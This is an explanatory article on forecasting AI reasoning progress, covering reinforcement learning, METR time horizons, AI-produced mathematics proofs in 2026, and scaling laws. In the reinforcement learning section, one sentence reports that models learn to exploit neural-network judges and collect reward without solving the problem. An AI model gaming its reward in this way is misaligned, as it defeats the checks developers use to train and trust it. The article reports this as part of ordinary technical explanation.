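# Forecasting the growth of AI reasoning abilities, and why it matters for safety

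## What is an AI reasoning system, and what does a forecast of its abilities predict?

An AI reasoning system is a computer program that solves problems whose steps depend on one another, so that an early mistake makes the later steps wrong. Examples include doing long multiplication, proving a theorem in geometry, and finding a bug in a large program. Nearly all current systems are built on language models, which are programs that learn from text how to continue it. Within about five years, these systems went from doing school arithmetic to proving famous open conjectures. Forecasting this growth has become a small field because companies and governments want to know which abilities are coming, and how soon, before they need safeguards against them.

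"Reasoning" here means success at such problems. Forecasting what the systems can do does not require settling whether their process resembles human thought.

### From predicting text to working through a problem

Developers begin by training the model to predict text. They take a vast quantity of text from the web, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the quantity to maximize is the sum, over every position in the text, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token there, given all the tokens before it. A model that is good at this can write fluent prose and a fair amount of working code, but it has more trouble with arithmetic.

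A model that answers 67 × 34 immediately has to produce the first digit of 2,278 before it has written any of the calculation. It may still get the answer right, from memory or by some shortcut, but this becomes less likely as the numbers grow. If the model instead writes 67 × 30 = 2,010, then 67 × 4 = 268, then 2,010 + 268 = 2,278, it can use the earlier lines to predict each new one, and no single prediction is hard. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought.

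At first, users got ordinary language models to produce chains of thought by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Developers also trained models on worked solutions written by people. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025) objected in *DeepSeek-R1* that such solutions are hard to collect in quantity, and that a model trained to copy them cannot become better than the people who wrote them.

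DeepSeek's alternative was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model tries a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. For the multiplication, the check compares the answer with 2,278. For code, a program runs the model's work against test cases. The check doesn't grade the steps in between. DeepSeek's version draws 16 attempts at each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach 2,278 and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the kind of working that led to right answers more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals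 the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made its experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model trained to predict text, without giving it human-written reasoning to copy. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the final score to 86.7%. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over earlier lines. DeepSeek attributes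 the growing length to the model's own adaptation, which is mostly fair, though one jump in both length and score came just when the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses a much smaller experiment to isolate what the reinforcement stage adds. The task is the parity problem, which here means determining whether 50 binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. It can be solved step by step by keeping a running tally, one digit at a time. The training data mixed short sequences with long ones that resembled chains of thought. Models trained with next-token prediction and then reinforcement learning did better than models trained with prediction alone.

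The check must be hard to exploit. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such judges and collect reward without solving the problem. The method works best for mathematics with definite answers and code with tests, and *SARL* (2026) describes the dependence on automatic checks as a bottleneck for other kinds of tasks.

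In the last stage, the model is used as an agent, which means it acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. The nonprofit METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, builds agents by combining a model with a "scaffold", software that supplies the tools and passes each result back to the model. A typical task is to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small data file. An agent can open the file, write the script, run it, read the error message and fix the faulty line. Unlike in the multiplication example, the model works partly from information outside its own text, such as error messages, and a bad step may delete a file.

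### Four things a forecast may be about

Most measurement of these systems starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the simplest forecast predicts a benchmark score. Such forecasts soon stop being useful. The best models' score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked. That puts MMLU near saturation, the point at which top models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation can occur below 100% because some benchmarks contain faulty questions. Scores are also hard to interpret because no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer,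 on which every degree is the same size, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. A five-point gain on a test may reflect a large improvement or a trivial one.

A forecast may instead concern the length or difficulty of the tasks a model can do. The best-known such measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the model itself runs, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Tasks of similar length can also differ in difficulty. In the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan observed that people who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and that people who can solve a simple differential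 equation may need about the same, although far fewer people can do the second task. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that the measure deliberately sets expertise aside to get closer to how much sustained action a task demands.

Other forecasts give dates for milestones, such as the automation of AI research or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), loosely a system that matches people at most intellectual work. These dates mean little without the milestone's definition. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor, a seemingly similar milestone, was 2116. Respondents may have been thinking about deployment in the second case, or may simply have reacted to the phrasing.

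Finally, a forecast may be about an effect on the world, such as a change in employment, economic growth, or the number of successful cyberattacks. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when an ability first exists (probably inside the company that built the system), when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major impact on labor until 2045 can therefore both be right.

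A correct prediction in 2020 that leading models would pass 86% on MMLU by 2024 would have been useless for estimating how many office jobs would disappear. Exam questions are separate and include all the necessary information, while work involves sequences of tasks that depend on one another. If a job consists of 20 such tasks, and a model gets each of them right 95% of the time with nobody catching the errors, it will complete the whole job correctly only about 36% of the time. Forecasts of task length take some account of this, but METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. METR's test tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

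An accurate forecast of METR's measure may still greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the measure with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for AI on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare projections with company reports about different tasks.

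Real abilities can take time to have an effect. Factories in the United States adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues cite this precedent with some caution, because software spreads faster than motors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The delay hardly matters for some dangers. A model that can break into computer systems is a threat as soon as one person uses it that way, regardless of its effect on economic statistics.

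### How to read a forecast

A good forecast states its uncertainty. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, so she thought a higher and a lower figure equally likely. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so she gave a one-in-five chance to a figure below 15 and the same chance to one above 40. Within weeks, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December. A result of 100 hours would fall in the top fifth of her original forecast. One such miss is weak evidence of a bad forecasting method, since results should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five, but a long run of misses in the same direction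 would be stronger evidence.

An interval can also describe the uncertainty in a measurement. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which was wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model. That interval reflects uncertainty about an existing model, whereas Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours reflected uncertainty about the future. Measurement uncertainty adds to forecast uncertainty and can make a forecast impossible to score. METR, for example, called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

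For milestones, forecasters usually give a probability by a date, such as a 50% chance by 2047. That figure doesn't show how the probability is spread across earlier and later years. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance by 2047 might put the chance within the next three years at 2% or at 15%, and that difference could matter more than the median date to a government deciding how fast to prepare.

Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so one minute is as far from one hour as one hour is from 60 hours. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals appears to lie flat and then shoot upward on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic one it forms a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the doubling time has changed. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for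 the period from 2019 to 2025. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* interprets the same chart as bending during 2024, after which the doubling time was nearer 3.5 months.

To turn a doubling time of *d* months into yearly growth, raise 2 to the power 12/*d*. Small differences in *d* have large consequences:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for a one-hour horizon to reach 40 hours |
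|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 64 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 37 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 19 months |

By the same arithmetic, the difference between a true horizon of 12 hours and one of 16 is about three months of progress at the seven-month pace, or six weeks at the 3.6-month pace. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* therefore advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current point. That advice is sound for errors of this size. But the interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though it looks short on a logarithmic chart, spans more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the slower pace. An error that large in the latest points can distort the slope too.

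Forecasters use four main methods. In trend extrapolation, they extend the past growth of a measured quantity, such as task length. In prediction from compute, they estimate how much computation will go into future models and infer the models' abilities from that. Models of AI-driven research add a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, so the pace of growth can itself change. The fourth method is human judgment, in which forecasters collect probabilities from experts, practiced generalist forecasters, or traders on prediction markets. In practice, people mix these methods. Cotra, for example, extrapolated a trend to somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised her median to 24 because she suspected that the trend had sped up.

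## How far have AI reasoning abilities come?

Each of these methods needs a record of past progress, and mathematics has the clearest one. People broadly agree that an Olympiad problem is harder than a school exercise, and that a conjecture good mathematicians have failed to resolve for decades is usually harder than either.

### From word problems to Olympiad gold

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., OpenAI, October 2021) introduced a benchmark of 8,500 school word problems, each taking two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, solved about a third of the test problems even after training on thousands of worked solutions. Adding a second model, trained to pick the best of many attempts, raised the score to about 55%. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language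 Models* that another model, PaLM, went from 18% to 57% on the same benchmark when the examples in its prompt included the intermediate steps. This gain required no retraining, so the early weakness came partly from how people were using the models.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. On that year's AIME, a high school mathematics competition, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, averaged 12%, while o1 averaged 74% with one attempt at each problem. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published both the model and the training method, so other developers could copy the approach. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project, which builds hard mathematics benchmarks, high school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems that Epoch AI had designed so that only top human experts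 could solve them.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's strongest school students six proof problems over two days. On the July 2025 problems, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. The year before, Google DeepMind's silver-medal systems had needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and had run for up to three days on some of them. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem in 2025. In an interview with Scientific American, two members of the OpenAI team presented this as progress against hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up with confidence.

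### Open problems in 2026

Olympiad setters know a solution to every problem they set, while a research problem may have no known solution, but some problems listed as "open" have already been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had found solutions other people had already published. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps the standard list of Erdős's problems, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved for years without anyone updating the list, so a count of solved Erdős problems partly measures how well people have searched the literature.

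In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced new mathematics by disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed that, however the points are arranged, this count grows more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements in which the count grows faster than *n* raised to some fixed power above 1. The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. OpenAI had not built the model for this problem. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the disproof while the company was evaluating it during development.

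In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as one that sends a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three new coordinates, each a polynomial in the old ones. It held that if the determinant of the map's derivatives, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first. To check the counterexample, one computes the determinant and confirms that two different points land in the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

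The pace then picked up. In August, OpenAI's next model, Astra, produced ten results using tokens that would cost about $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, according to the company, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow do not always have smooth solutions. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The work took about 88 hours, according to Hutchison's *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (2026). It used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing, according to a Scientific American report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

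On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, almost all of them the work of one agent given one prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release in detail. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and got publishable results on about 9% of them. The company described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, which would put full solutions at about 6% of the problems posed. Each result took roughly three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, or "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still small compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

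How much of this is certain depends on how much has been checked in Lean, a programming language for proofs. An author writes each step of an argument as code, and Lean rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier ones. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results, while *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, puts the share at about a third. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this rate normal for research mathematics.

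One of the formally checked results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from its predicted value. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which limits the error in the predicted count to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes below 10<sup>24</sup>. The new bound limits the error there to roughly 10<sup>21</sup>, while Riemann's conjecture would limit it to roughly 10<sup>12</sup>. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that people who come to understand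 the ideas will find some.

On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It covers half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

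According to Hutchison, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself came on November 20 from Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who had worked on it with Claude for about 41 days. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there is no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The work was more collaborative than the October results. Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

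The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
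- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Comparing the statements matters because a flawless Lean proof of the wrong theorem does not solve the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof that OpenAI announced with it. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument is correct.

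AI has also changed how proofs are checked. In May 2026, Meta released formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they turned out to be full of errors. By early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents had translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and experts were satisfied with the result. In November the company reported doing the same job in 30 hours. Quanta Magazine now writes as if all known mathematics will eventually be formalized. AI also speeds up the checking of ordinary written proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, a mathematician at Stanford posted a 940-page attempt at the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

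### Counting the solved problems

Lists of AI successes can mislead because companies choose which results to announce. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) tried to correct for this by first ranking open problems by how often papers mention them, then checking what had happened to each. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four.

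Among the top 300 problems in the count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release, 78 of 372. This later record does not fit the common explanation that machines are good at searching for odd cases and so mostly refute conjectures, though the unit distance and Jacobian results of the spring and summer fitted it well.

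Frequency of mention measures fame, which is only loosely related to difficulty or importance. The companies may also have focused on famous problems, so that the top 100 were resolved faster than obscure problems of equal difficulty. METR (2026) tried a similar measure in August with older lists, such as Hilbert's problems and the Millennium problems, and concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up but the size of the change was hard to measure. Most of the results described above came after that. Since 32 problems were resolved, against a previous annual record of four, no plausible change to the ranking would eliminate the acceleration, though it could alter the exact multiple.

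### A result from medicine

Mathematics may have moved first because it is easy to check. Hutchison orders the sciences by how quickly and cheaply a hypothesis can be tested, with mathematics and computer science at the fast end and biology at the slow end because of its laboratory work. This order fits how reinforcement learning works, since it needs an automatic check. Protein structure prediction is an apparent exception, because AI succeeded at it years before it proved famous theorems, but that field had decades of solved structures and a blind competition to score each prediction.

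Medical diagnosis lies in the middle, because the answers are known for past cases but not for new patients. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and summarized it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same kind of simulated case, in which they had to ask questions and order tests to reach a diagnosis instead of reading a full case history. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with access to reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

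In Microsoft's earlier version of the experiment, physicians worked without search engines or colleagues and averaged 20% accuracy, as *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) reports. Providing reference materials addresses one complaint about that setup. Including emergency cases addresses another, that the journal's puzzles are too unusual to show much about ordinary practice. But the study still compares AI with generalists, who would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist. Simulated patients also give clear answers, and nobody has to examine them. The study is good evidence that AI can choose which facts to gather and reason from them, but weaker evidence of how it would do in a hospital.

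### Do the models only imitate reasoning?

Some researchers doubt that any of these scores reflect reasoning. A model might do well because its training text contained similar problems, in which case it should fail once a problem gets long or unfamiliar enough. The best-known case for this view is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They avoided standard benchmarks, whose answers may have leaked into training text. Instead, they used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps, and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping colored checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

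The Apple team compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Past a certain puzzle size, neither kind solved any. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the full algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle but went wrong after about four in the river crossing, which the team took as a sign that the model had seen few large river crossings in training.

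Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), began partly as a joke and named Claude as a co-author, but it made two serious points. The first was that long Tower of Hanoi solutions didn't fit within the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. A puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, which at about ten tokens a move needs more than 300,000 tokens. Some of the models wrote that they were stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models he tried wrote correct ones. His second point was more damaging to Apple, whose team had scored the models as failing river crossings that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

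The output limit explains only some of the failures. Models were already having trouble at around eight disks, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles, letting the models answer a few moves at a time, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. However, they easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, so the most striking failure Apple reported disappears on solvable puzzles.

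Some of the collapse may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for a solution with one wrong move. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time will finish eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, less than 1% of the time. On a graph, that looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy on each move is the same. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves. The scoring cannot explain why the chains of thought shrank, which remains Apple's most interesting finding. From the exchange, it seems fair to conclude that the models of mid-2025 were unreliable at carrying out long mechanical procedures in their own text, and sometimes gave up early.

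The proofs of 2026 rule out the simplest version of the imitation objection, because a model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written. There is some evidence for a subtler version, in which the models recombine techniques that people invented. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick of his own in the solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and remarked that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. The October proof about the zeta function likewise combined two existing methods that nobody had managed to make compatible. Recombination of this kind has now settled questions on which experts had spent careers,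 so forecasters have little reason to expect lower scores even if they consider it imitation.

The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. Apple's models worked alone and had to get every move right, whereas a model writing in Lean gets immediate feedback when a step fails and can try again, millions of times if necessary. Even with that advantage available, OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October. In mathematics, a failed attempt uses some computing and a checker can reject it, but much open-ended work has no such check, so somebody has to find the errors by hand.

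## What has driven the growth, and could it stall?

Four inputs account for most of AI's progress from school arithmetic to research mathematics. Developers train models with more computing power, find algorithms that get more out of each calculation, apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers, and let finished models compute for longer on each problem. Each input has its own limits and its own curve of returns on extra spending, so one can stop growing while the others continue.

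### Training compute and better algorithms

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. For frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones at a given date, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Part of the growth in compute comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has multiplied by about 1.4 each year.

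With more compute, developers can train a larger model, use more training text, or both. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text, so doubling both the parameters and the text takes four times as much compute.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI found that the compute required for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year. When they looked only at open models, to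 control for the effects of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware, they got an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms, so that models from different years can be compared. Fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency multiply to fifteenfold growth in effective compute. The efficiency figure is much less certain than the compute figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute anyone has used to reach each level of ability, and estimates that efficiency grows 60-fold a year. That estimate measures how fast followers catch up to a level already reached. Followers can train on the outputs of stronger models, which the leader cannot do, so the lower estimates are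 probably a better guide to progress at the frontier.

### What ten times more compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that training on text improves predictably with compute. They measured the model's loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. The relation can be written as a power law:

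*L*(*C*) = *E* + *k* · *C*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *C* is training compute and *E* is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find *k* and α by fitting the curve to smaller training runs, then use it to predict the loss of larger ones.

For example, in round numbers, if *E* is 1.70, the model's current loss is 2.20 and α is 0.15, then the reducible part of the loss is 0.50. Ten times more compute multiplies that part by 10<sup>−0.15</sup>, or about 0.71, which reduces it to 0.35 and the total loss to 2.05. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises only from 11% to 13%, but the gains multiply along a text, so a typical passage of 100 tokens becomes about two million times more probable. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundredfold increase,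 or almost three years.

The curve keeps falling toward *E*, and every tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining gap. But the formula predicts only loss. It doesn't show how low the loss must be before a model can do long multiplication or find a proof, so forecasters have to get that link from another source.

### The S-shaped curve of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing). They trained a model of eight billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The share of correct attempts, *R*, fitted this formula:

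*R*(*C*) = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the climb is. For the team's best recipe, *A* was 0.61 and *B* was close to 2.

The table compares the two curves. The loss column continues the example above, and the last column starts at a tenth of *C*<sub>mid</sub> with *B* equal to 2.

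| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss left in text prediction | Share of the total reinforcement learning gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 99.99% |

Two tenfold increases in compute take reinforcement learning from almost none of its possible gains to almost all of them, and a third adds very little. A forecaster who saw only the rapid improvement in the middle would greatly overestimate the gain from the next increase.

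But the ceiling applies only to a fixed model, set of problems and recipe, and developers can change all three. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer chains of thought slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A much larger model passed the smaller one's best performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Spending on ordinary training therefore also increases what reinforcement learning can achieve, and the frontier may move from one S-curve to the next without reaching a plateau.

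Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. But that is only one doubling of compute, and forecasts of AI progress have to look many doublings ahead. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found theoretical support both for an S-curve and for a line that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The middle of an S-curve looks much like such a line, so data from there may not show whether there is a ceiling or where it is. They also found that how reliably results could be extrapolated depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

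They trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared the solutions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies that one of the models, Qwen3-14B, used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. After training, it mostly chose better among strategies it already had, though 12.7% of its answers used one that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. If reinforcement learning mainly selects among existing strategies, its ceiling depends heavily on the model it starts from.

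### How extra computing helps a finished model

Inference compute is the computing a trained model uses while working on a task. A model can use more of it by producing a longer chain of thought, or by making many separate attempts and keeping one that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

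Repeated attempts help less on real sets of problems, because *p* varies between problems. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues' original Qwen model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 34% of them. It would have solved practically all of them if they had been equally hard, so its chance on most of the rest must have been close to zero. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the two figures to 9.9% and 51%. On many mathematics tests, however, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024.

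### Why a new input produces a burst

When developers started using reinforcement learning on reasoning, it took a small share of the compute used to train a model. For R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used on text prediction. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025, estimated about 20% for the finished R1 and less than 1% for a comparable model from Nvidia. When the share is this small, a company can multiply its reinforcement learning many times over by reassigning chips it already has. OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, which had come out four months earlier.

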